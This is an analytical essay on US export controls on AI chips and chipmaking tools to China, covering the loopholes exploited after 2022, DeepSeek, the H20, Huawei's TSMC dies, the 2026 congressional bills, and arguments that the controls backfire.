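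RAND argues that a faster fix would have forced DeepSeek to use the much weaker H20. On 2,048 H20s, V3's main training run would then have taken nearly a year instead of 54 days. But DeepSeek's parent also had 10,000 A100s from before the controls. These have about as much raw processing power as 3,200 H800s, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3. The A100s had slower connections and could not use the 8-bit number format that sped up V3's training, so the work would have taken longer, and DeepSeek would have had fewer chips left for experiments. A perfect rule in October 2022 would probably have delayed V3 rather than prevented it.

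The gap may have mattered more for the rest of China's AI industry than for DeepSeek. The H800s used to train V3 were worth roughly $41 million, less than half a percent of what Chinese customers paid Nvidia that year.

### The H20

The October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800 but still allowed the H20, which has a weak processor and very fast memory. CSIS cites reports that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024. Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers came to $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Allen presumes that H20s made up most of this.

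A million H20s have about as much processing power as 150,000 H100s, but for inference they are equivalent to considerably more. Inference was taking up a growing share of AI computing. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips, and Barclays expected it to reach 70% of demand for AI compute by 2026.

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 strengthened the case for limiting memory because they need much more inference. RAND adds that inference helps companies develop better models, since they can use a model's outputs as training data. Even a chip that is good only at inference can therefore contribute to the next model.

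BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 but did not restrict Nvidia's H20 processor, which contains it. Chinese chip designers could no longer import the fastest memory for their own products, but ordinary Chinese companies could still import the same kind of memory attached to an H20. Lin and Heim wanted BIS to close this gap quickly. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned the H20, but they left office in January 2025 without doing so, leaving the decision to the Trump administration.

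### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

In 2020, the first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Huawei got them anyway by ordering through shell companies.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and that Huawei now has all of them. Huawei's later chip, the Ascend 910C, packages two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory, so 2 million dies are enough for 1 million chips. Industry sources said that only about 75% of the chips survive packaging, which leaves roughly 750,000.

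DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance on inference, so 750,000 of them would match about 450,000 H100s at that task. DeepSeek considered them unattractive for training. The number of dies is also uncertain. RAND, writing a month before Allen, said only that TSMC had made "at minimum, hundreds of thousands". Every 100,000 dies yield about 37,500 finished chips, so 500,000 dies would give Huawei fewer than 190,000 chips.

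Even the lower number of dies would have been valuable to Huawei, because SMIC, its main supplier in China, was struggling to make them. By Allen's estimates of SMIC's output and yield at the end of 2024, SMIC would have needed all of its 7-nanometre capacity for about six months to make 2 million working dies.

These orders already broke the rules, so a lower performance limit would not have prevented them. They went through because TSMC did not find out who the real customer was, and BIS had not told foundries to treat advanced designs with suspicion. BIS did so in January 2025, about three months after the orders came to light.

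Chinese companies had used fronts before. *Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025) recounts that the US blacklisted the server maker Sugon in June 2019 for supplying the Chinese military. Sugon soon set up another company, Nettrix, which became an Nvidia partner. Huawei had more reason than almost anyone to try the same thing, so a duty to check customers would have made sense well before 2025.

### Memory bought before the ban

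Huawei could not use the TSMC dies in AI chips without high-bandwidth memory, and the US gave it time to buy some. CSIS says the plan to restrict this memory leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, while RAND dates the first reports to July. BIS did not impose the restriction until December. Industry sources told Allen that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of planned production. Most of the memory came from Samsung in South Korea, possibly through shell companies.

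Allen blames the slow process of getting agencies to agree and calls the result an "egregious failure". He compares it to debating whether to launch a surprise attack and settling on "attacking without the surprise".

This delay is hard to defend, because BIS had itself cited the danger of stockpiling when it introduced the 2022 rule at short notice. BIS may not have been able to prevent the leak, but it could have moved faster afterwards. The delay also made the TSMC orders more damaging, because many of Huawei's dies would have sat unused if the company had run short of memory.

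### Stockpiled chipmaking machines

SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips before October 2022. An interviewee in The Wire China said officials had expected the loss of spare parts and maintenance to force the company to shut down or sharply reduce production. Instead, SMIC kept its factory running and improved its technology.

SMIC also bought more machines while it still could. The most important foreign supplier is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The Netherlands did not restrict ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines until mid-2023, several months after the American rule. By then SMIC had reportedly acquired enough DUV machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at two advanced plants, far more than its other equipment could handle.

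That other equipment etches wafers, deposits thin layers of material on them and inspects the results, and much of it is American. BIS banned exports of some of these machines to anyone in China, but it restricted others only if the buyer would use them for advanced chips. According to Allen's sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chip and had no ties to Huawei. They bought more machines than they needed, a strategy one source summed up as "buy everything you can, while you can", and sold the surplus to SMIC between late 2024 and early 2025. Machines from a Huawei plant in Dongguan also went to SMIC.

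SMIC now had the equipment it had been short of, and it planned to raise its output of 7-nanometre wafers from 20,000 to 50,000 a month by the end of 2025. The resale was illegal without a new licence, but BIS had little power to stop a transfer between two factories inside China.

BIS could have avoided this by banning exports of the machines to anywhere in China, but that would have cost American toolmakers heavily, because they sell a lot of equipment to Chinese factories that make ordinary chips. The toolmakers argued for targeted restrictions and largely got them. One person familiar with those discussions told The Wire China that this "may actually have been a mistake".

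### A small agency with a large job

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million when Allen published his study. It has to license and police all kinds of American exports with both civilian and military uses, and chips are one category among hundreds. Nvidia's yearly sales to China were about 85 times BIS's budget.

A few days before he left office, Alan Estevez, who led BIS from 2022 to January 2025, said in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* that the agency's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office that screens foreign technology in products such as cars. Over the same period, the number of licence applications had at least doubled. He said the computer system was so old that staff had to search by hand for the licences a blacklisted company had received.

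In a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said there were about 175 enforcement officers. He said this was too few to stop chips from being smuggled onward after they are made outside the US and sold lawfully to a third country.

More staff would have helped most with the shell companies and the resold machines, because someone has to investigate who the buyers are. They would have helped less with the A800, because BIS needed only a few people who understood chip design to notice the problem, and after that the obstacle was getting agencies to agree.

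Congress sets the budget, so BIS could not solve this problem alone. The Trump administration later proposed a 59% increase in funding, but by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences, according to The Wire China.

### Why Allen thinks half-measures are the worst choice

Allen concludes that the worst option for the US is to "regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement". He thinks this describes much of what the first Trump administration and the Biden administration did. In his view, such a policy has nearly all the drawbacks of a strict one and none of the strategic benefits.

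The argument is that broad controls have drawbacks as soon as the US announces them, whether or not they work well. Chinese companies start to stockpile and look for other suppliers, Beijing has another reason to subsidise its own industry, and allies come under pressure to give up sales. The benefits depend on how many chips and machines the controls actually keep out of China. A control that lets half of them through may therefore provoke almost as strong a reaction as one that lets through very few.

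Allen overstates both the costs of the early controls and their lack of benefits. Loopholes reduced one large cost, lost sales for American companies. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. The controls also had some benefits, as Allen himself believes. He cites DeepSeek's complaints about chip shortages as evidence that they worked, and in December 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that they had "contributed significantly" to America's lead despite their flaws (Allen 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). His evidence supports the more modest claim that loopholes wasted much of the controls' potential.

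The argument also does not show that the US should close the loopholes. Someone who thinks Chinese companies will always find new ones could accept Allen's reasoning and conclude that the US should drop the controls. Allen believes officials can do better by moving faster, and in a passage Yuan quotes, he prefers "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls to an elaborate policy that arrives too late.

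### What former officials say in reply

Estevez admitted at CSIS in January 2025 that the first rule "didn't get the parameter exactly right." He said that he had never made a semiconductor and that almost no one on his team had either. They learned what makes a good AI chip by talking to chip companies, AI companies and a new Commerce Department office that subsidises American chip factories. Thea Kendler, another senior BIS official at the time, told The Wire China that officials did the best they could with the information they had, which kept changing.

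That is a fair defence of the mistake in October 2022, but it does not excuse the ten months officials took to issue the new rule after December 2022, when they clearly understood the mistake.

Officials also had to persuade allies to join the controls. The US had been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for months before it acted alone in October 2022. Three weeks later, at a Washington think tank event, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez called the American rule a "down payment" that showed allies the US would bear costs too. The talks then sped up, and by the end of January 2023 both countries had agreed to join. Estevez has since said he worried that pushing too hard would damage other parts of these relationships. Japan, for example, hosts the US Seventh Fleet.

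The need for allies largely explains why SMIC could stockpile Dutch lithography machines. It explains much less about the A800 and H800, American products that the US could restrict on its own. It also does not explain why BIS let Chinese companies buy some American machines based on a promise.

Nvidia obeyed the law as written. Any numerical limit encourages companies to sell products just below it, and according to Allen, the controls were partly meant to protect American companies' revenue by letting them sell less advanced chips. The government's mistake was to set the limit so high that Nvidia could still sell China a slightly weakened A100.

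Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that stricter rules in 2022 might also have brought harsher retaliation. He says the administration kept the controls narrow partly to show China that it was holding back and that a strong response would be unwise. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, a step Sullivan calls "quite manageable". He contrasts this with 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs of 145% and China responded much more forcefully.

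Sullivan is defending his own policy, and nobody can know how China would have reacted to a stricter one. His argument is somewhat persuasive against a ban on all chipmaking machines, which would have threatened a much larger part of China's economy. It is not very persuasive against an earlier ban on the A800, because the administration banned that chip in 2023 and Sullivan describes China's retaliation against the chip controls as cautious.

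Chinese companies might also have started stockpiling sooner if they had expected stricter rules. The memory maker YMTC, for example, began a campaign to replace its American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to it. More than 800 people from YMTC and its partners worked on the campaign full time. But buyers need time to stockpile, so the risk of early stockpiling is a better argument for acting quickly than for setting weaker limits.

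### Which gaps officials could have foreseen

| Gap | What officials knew, and when | Could they have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Nvidia's method surprised them in 2022; they understood the problem by December 2022 | Yes, for most of the year that sales continued |
| H20 | The case for limiting memory grew much stronger with reasoning models in late 2024 | Yes by December 2024; less clearly in October 2023 |
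| TSMC dies | Chinese companies had used fronts since at least 2019; the scale emerged in October 2024 | Partly, with earlier checks on customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | BIS had warned about stockpiling in 2022 | Largely, by acting soon after the leak |
| Dutch lithography machines | They knew that allies had not yet agreed | Only with faster diplomacy |
| Resold American machines | They knew the rule relied on what buyers said | Yes, but at a high cost to toolmakers |
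| BIS's resources | Estevez was asking for more in 2022 | Only with money from Congress |

The argument that the early controls were too weak relies most on hindsight in the case of the H20. In October 2023, most discussion of the controls was about training, for which the H20 is poorly suited, and OpenAI did not release o1 until almost a year later. Officials could have known that fast memory helps inference, but they had less reason to think inference would matter so much.

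The A800 is harder to judge. Officials did not know about Nvidia's fuses, but an experienced chip engineer could have warned them that Nvidia might slow down an existing chip. According to CSIS, nearly all makers of advanced chips design their products to tolerate defects. Officials also expected evasion. "Of course they're going to try to circumvent this," Estevez told a CNAS audience in October 2022, and he promised to look for ways to stop it. BIS then took almost a year to close a gap that Nvidia had opened legally.

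## The case for tightening the controls after DeepSeek

DeepSeek succeeded with about 2,000 slightly weakened chips, so anyone who wanted tighter controls afterwards had to explain why withholding more chips would help. Amodei gave the best-known answer, days after R1 appeared. FAI's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion that week. The argument has four premises:

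1. AI companies spend efficiency gains on better models, so the gains do not reduce their demand for chips.
2. The most capable AI systems will need millions of chips.
3. China can get millions of chips only if the controls fail.
4. A temporary American lead could become a lasting one, because AI can speed up AI research.

Amodei also assumes that it would be better for the United States and its allies to lead in AI than for China to lead, because China's government is authoritarian and would act more freely abroad if it matched the US in AI. He says the controls aim to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that people in China should still benefit from AI in medicine and science.

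### Unipolar and bipolar outcomes

Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, he compared such a system to a country of 10 million people, all Nobel-level experts in many fields. They would speed up science and economic growth, but they could also analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

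He was sure that several American companies would have enough chips to build such systems, so he thought the outcome depended on China:

- In a bipolar world, China also gets millions of chips and both countries have these systems. Amodei doubts that this would stay balanced. He thinks China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and that its industrial base could help it take the lead "not just for AI but for everything".
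- In a unipolar world, China cannot get the chips, and only the US and its allies have these systems. Amodei was unsure how long this would last, but thought the lead might become permanent.

The military reasoning is the least developed part of Amodei's essay. He gives no evidence that China would devote more of its AI to military use than the US would. His point about industry is more convincing. FAI notes that the US has world-class drone companies but lacks China's capacity to build millions of units. If AI makes weapons much easier to design, the country that can build more of them gains an advantage. But then an American lead in AI might also bring less military power than Amodei hopes.

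### Whether efficiency increases the demand for chips

The idea that efficiency can increase consumption is called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had made Britain burn more coal. FAI applies the idea to cars, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable.

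A method that halves the compute needed for a given result will lead companies to buy more chips only if they then want more than twice as much AI. Amodei thinks they will. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. After costs halve, a company can reach 40% for $5 million, or still spend $10 million and reach about 46%. He expects companies to keep spending, and usually to spend more, because a better model is worth so much.

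So far he has been right. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025. The agency expected the total to grow by 75% in 2026, which implies at least $700 billion. Not all of it pays for chips or even for AI, but the companies clearly did not cut back in response to cheaper training.

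Efficiency gains also let companies with few chips reach any fixed level of ability. FAI accepts this and expects models as good as the best of 2024 to spread "by default". The controls can therefore delay China's access to a particular capability but not prevent it indefinitely.

### Whether the best systems need millions of chips, and whether China could get them

Amodei estimated that the decisive systems would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies are now spending that much, so they evidently think they need the hardware, but less might still be enough. Amodei did not say how many of the millions of chips would train a single model and how many would run experiments or serve customers. If most of them serve customers, China could build a very capable model with far fewer, and its military might not need to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

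A lack of money would not stop China from buying millions of AI chips, so the obstacle has to be supply. FAI cites a Chinese plan from January 2025 to invest one trillion yuan, about $139 billion, in AI data centres. At $20,000 a chip, that would pay for almost 7 million chips if China spent it all on them. Amodei thinks that China could not hide smuggling on this scale and that Huawei's chips will not be competitive any time soon.

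But a few more years of H20 sales at the 2024 rate would have given China millions of chips legally, though with much less processing power than the same number of H100s. The argument makes more sense if it is about total computing power rather than the number of chips. It also explains why Amodei, FAI and RAND all wanted to ban the H20.

### How long an American lead would last

An advantage in chips can be roughly converted into a lead in years. Suppose that better methods multiply what a chip can achieve by *g* each year, and that American laboratories have *r* times as much compute as Chinese ones. If both sides know the same methods and China's compute stays constant, China can match today's best American model after log *r* / log *g* years. The table uses the two estimates of *g* discussed earlier, 4 and 3.

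| American advantage in compute | Delay if efficiency grows 4× a year | Delay if efficiency grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 14 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 25 months |

Each time the controls halve China's compute, they delay China by another six to eight months. The delay is shorter if China keeps adding chips. If its stock of chips doubles every year, a tenfold American advantage in compute delays it by about 13 months instead of 20. Even strict controls would therefore probably delay China by a year or two, unless the American advantage became much larger than tenfold.

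Whether a year's lead matters depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the US is 14 months ahead when AI makes research five times faster. In the 14 months before China reaches the same point, American laboratories would make progress that previously would have taken 70 months. The two countries' models would then be much further apart, but China would still be only 14 months behind if it followed the same path. To make the lead permanent, the US would have to use that period to gain some other advantage, perhaps a military one, or keep a large lead in the chips that research requires. Amodei does not explain how the lead would become permanent, and calls it only a possibility. The gap between the models could also shrink if further improvements became harder to find.

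As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading American laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Amodei's argument requires this kind of acceleration. However, people still direct the work and review the results, and no company has announced a system better than almost everyone at almost everything. The period covered by Amodei's forecast ends in about a year.

He allowed for a later date in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He also conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. The case for strict controls therefore depends on timing. Someone who expects the decisive systems around 2040 has much less reason to support strict controls today, because they may no longer matter by then.

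Amodei also told ChinaTalk that if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. This would be difficult with a shorter lead, since six months is most of the 7 to 10 months by which he thought V3 trailed American models.

China could also close the gap by stealing a model's weights or by distilling the model. Amodei said he did not want China to steal powerful models, and he expected distillation to be a continuing problem, like other problems in cybersecurity. Chip controls do not prevent either. But a stolen model still needs chips to run, and a country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. If the power of a "country of geniuses" comes from the size of its population, this is a large disadvantage. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best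 model internal, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access. An advantage in chips is therefore harder to lose than an advantage in models, though it may come to depend more on inference than on training.

### Shared methods, free weights and scarce chips

Supporters of tighter controls make three further arguments. The first is that DeepSeek published its methods, so companies with more chips can use them too, and will benefit most. This is correct in absolute terms, since a method that doubles efficiency is equivalent to 100,000 extra chips for a company that has 100,000, but only 2,000 for a company that has 2,000. On Amodei's illustrative curve, however, doubling effective compute adds about six percentage points to both companies' scores, so publication does not increase the American lead, although it does make it harder for China to overtake the US through efficiency.

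Another argument is that a free model still needs chips to run. V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100s, and a company with millions of users needs many such groups. Amodei told ChinaTalk that someone has to serve every model from a cloud, whether or not its weights are available. Chinese companies therefore cannot escape a chip shortage by giving their models away. Users in other countries can run those models on American chips, though, so the controls do little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad.

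The reallocation argument is that every chip Nvidia sold to China was one fewer for other buyers, since Nvidia has had more demand than it could meet. FAI predicted that ending the controls would make GPUs more expensive for American companies and much cheaper for Chinese ones. The H20's processor is as large as the H100's and takes up about as much of TSMC's capacity, so the silicon in a million H20s could in principle have gone into a million H100s, with more than six times the total processing power. The real loss was probably smaller, since Nvidia may have made some H20s from processors that were too flawed for an H100.

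This argument is strongest in the short term, because over a few years Nvidia can order more capacity, and sales to China help pay for it. But the shortage has lasted. Manufacturing, packaging and memory supply all still lagged demand for AI chips in December 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited by ABC News.

### What tightening has meant in practice

Congress is close to adopting several measures that supporters of tighter controls have proposed since early 2025. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three bills on chip exports. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell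 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so attaching a measure to it greatly improves the measure's chances of becoming law.

| Measure | Supporters include | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on H20-class chips | Amodei, FAI, RAND | The Trump administration required licences in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant them |
| GAIN AI Act: American buyers get priority over Chinese ones | Senator Jim Banks (Republican) | Congress removed it from the 2025 defence bill |
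| AI OVERWATCH Act: no Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | Banks; Senator Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act: checks on where exported chips are | Warren; Representative Bill Foster (Democrat) | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act: wider controls on chipmaking tools | Warren; Representative Michael Baumgartner (Republican) | In the defence bill, in a softer form |
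| Remote Access Security Act: licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | FAI | The House passed it in 2024 but the Senate did not; the defence bill has a similar requirement |
| More money and better technology for BIS | FAI; former BIS head Alan Estevez | The Trump administration proposed 59% more; Congress sets the budget in separate spending bills |

The GAIN AI Act would have written the reallocation argument into law. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

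Banks had already got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for Blackwell chips such as the B300, because they are far above the limit for case-by-case review that it set in January 2026. The Act would mainly stop the president from changing that policy until about the middle of 2028, which covers the years that Amodei considered most likely to be decisive but not the whole period to 2030. The H200 would remain available under licence, although Faisal writes that Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

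The Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the US legally and then disappear. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to check a chip's location: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chip. The last works because signals take time to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer unless something else could imitate the chip's reply.

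The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment, but its later actions make his account more plausible. On 30 November it announced that companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of users (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*).

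The act's weakness may be its timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the checks. If the final bill keeps that deadline, the checks might not start until the end of 2027. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the text allows "periodic" inspections. Owners who know when an inspection is due could move chips back beforehand.

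Rented compute needs separate rules because renting out a chip is not exporting it. FAI wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department power to control such rentals and still license American cloud companies. In early 2025, Amodei was less worried about rentals because the US can cut off access at once, although a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained. The November 2026 rule covers only shipments of chips, while the defence bill would also require a licence for remote access.

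The MATCH Act is meant to slow China's own chip production. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, which would mainly affect ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would require them to get American permission. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that even the softened version would ban the use of US technology in several important tools that companies can still sell to China. Beijing objected in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan to add the three bills to the defence package.

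### Who supports tighter controls

Support for tighter controls comes from both parties, and the main disagreement is between Congress and the White House. Besides Banks and Baumgartner, Republican supporters include John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, who backed another bipartisan bill on AI chips in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Democrats Warren, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two met in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

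The administration's position has changed. Howard Lutnick suggested stronger export controls at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. He became commerce secretary, and within a year the administration had agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China.

The bills' recent progress in Congress is due more to a scandal than to the argument about millions of chips. Huang admitted to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials allege that she has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips, which the company denies. The Business Times reports that the bills had been in preparation for months, but criticism of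 Huang and doubts about Nvidia's compliance persuaded lawmakers to back them.

Some supporters of tighter controls would profit from them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needs large amounts of compute, which would be cheaper if China could buy less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the Chip Security Act, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports this in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC.

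Opponents have money at stake too. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

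## The case that the controls backfire

Some critics think that the controls help China and that stricter ones would have helped it more. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's share price fell, takes this view. CSIS quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the restrictions.

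Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes this case in the most detail in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026. The title refers to the Biden administration's promise to place strict controls on only a few technologies. Triolo thinks the controls now cover whole supply chains. Susan Thornton, a former senior US diplomat, argued on his side in a public debate at Johns Hopkins University. Mitchell (2025), in *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*, reports her warning that the controls could hurt American companies, alienate allies and raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

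These critics tend to treat three claims as one: that scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient, that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient

According to Brookings, American companies with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use it carefully, because they can always add more chips. DeepSeek's engineers could not, so they looked for ways to train models with less compute. Brookings also expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, and then to have efficient methods as well as good hardware. Triolo cites mixtures of experts and low-precision arithmetic as examples of methods developed out of necessity. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise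 of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes V3 and R1 as an adjustment to the controls.

Gregory Allen accepts part of this argument in the CSIS study. He agrees that DeepSeek concentrated on improvements that suited the H800 because that was its most attractive line of research. But he points out that every leading laboratory, American or Chinese, was already pursuing efficiency and had a large financial incentive to do so. He adds that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed, and the cheap A100 cluster it built in 2021 supports this.

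Allen's reply doesn't fully settle the matter. Two laboratories can both want efficiency while one puts far more effort into it, and a company with 2,000 chips has fewer alternatives than one with 100,000. The disagreement is about how much extra efficiency the shortage produced, and a few kinds of evidence could help measure it.

One test is whether Chinese laboratories started to gain on American ones in efficiency after October 2022, as they should have if Zhang is right. DeepSeek's V3 was between on trend and about twice as efficient as the trend, so scarcity might explain a factor of two at most. But V3 is a single model, and comparison is very hard for outsiders because American companies keep most of their training costs private.

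The techniques themselves are more informative. Some of DeepSeek's work, such as reserving part of each chip to move data, mainly made up for the H800's slow links. The controls probably did cause that work, but it only won back performance that the controls had taken away. Other techniques help on any chip. Scarcity doesn't seem to be the main reason for those, since companies with plenty of chips were already using mixtures of experts and, reportedly, 8-bit training. Allen does say that some of DeepSeek's techniques were new, and these are the ones scarcity is most likely to explain.

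A better test would compare Chinese laboratories with one another, since they faced the same rules but had very different stocks of chips. If scarcity makes laboratories more efficient, those with the fewest chips should have improved the most, after accounting for differences in talent.

Even if scarcity did make Chinese labs more efficient, China would come out ahead only if the gain outweighed the lost compute. To break even, a lab with half as many chips must become twice as efficient as it otherwise would have been, and a lab with a tenth as many must become ten times as efficient. Gains large enough to offset the controls therefore become less plausible as the controls become stricter, which weakens the argument that stricter controls would have been worse.

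Liang Wenfeng seems not to have thought that the shortage helped DeepSeek. Allen reports that he said Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of H800s. That estimate seems too high for V3, whose engineers hid most of the delay caused by the chips' slow links. Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Chinese media in February 2025 that saving compute was the right path for China, but that compute was still "a necessary condition". Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but there is little evidence that it left Chinese AI better off overall.

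### Whether the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market

Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy from Huawei, since Nvidia's chips were faster and its programmers already knew CUDA. Triolo and several other critics think the controls changed this in four steps:

1. Chinese companies lose access to the best American products, or can no longer rely on getting them.
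2. They buy Chinese products instead and adapt their software and factories to them.
3. Chinese suppliers earn more money for research and learn from serving demanding customers.
4. Their products improve until they can compete with American ones, first in China and then abroad.

Triolo's main example is chipmaking equipment. He calls every Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign machines an "incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. The October 2022 rule also restricted tools for making advanced memory, which he considers a serious mistake. Memory does not need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese machines could replace foreign ones sooner in memory factories. Chinese toolmakers can then apply what they learn to the harder job of building machines for making processors.

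Chinese commentators said similar things about AI chips in November 2026, after Nvidia stopped shipping the Hopper chips it was licensed to sell in China. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Huo Jianguo, the former head of a trade research institute, complained that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. He said companies could turn to domestic chips wherever these were good enough. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said Nvidia would lose the advantage of CUDA once customers could run their models reliably on other hardware.

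Chen thought Chinese chips could already handle much of inference, and that companies had enough H20s and H200s to keep their current operations going for six to twelve months. But he expected the switch to Chinese chips to be much harder for training the next flagship models, which requires thousands of chips to work together for months. The newspaper has a strong reason to play down the effect of the controls, so this admission deserves some weight.

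The usual reply is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. A 2006 national science plan explicitly called for it in semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, dates the large state funding to 2014. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. But the US restricted the Chinese company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so the order may have been partly a reaction to American restrictions.

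This history shows that the controls did not create Beijing's ambition, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they changed what private companies buy. The state can subsidise a chip and tell its own offices to use it, but an AI laboratory would still prefer the chip that works best. Subsidies helped Chinese suppliers make chips, and the controls then gave private companies a reason to buy them.

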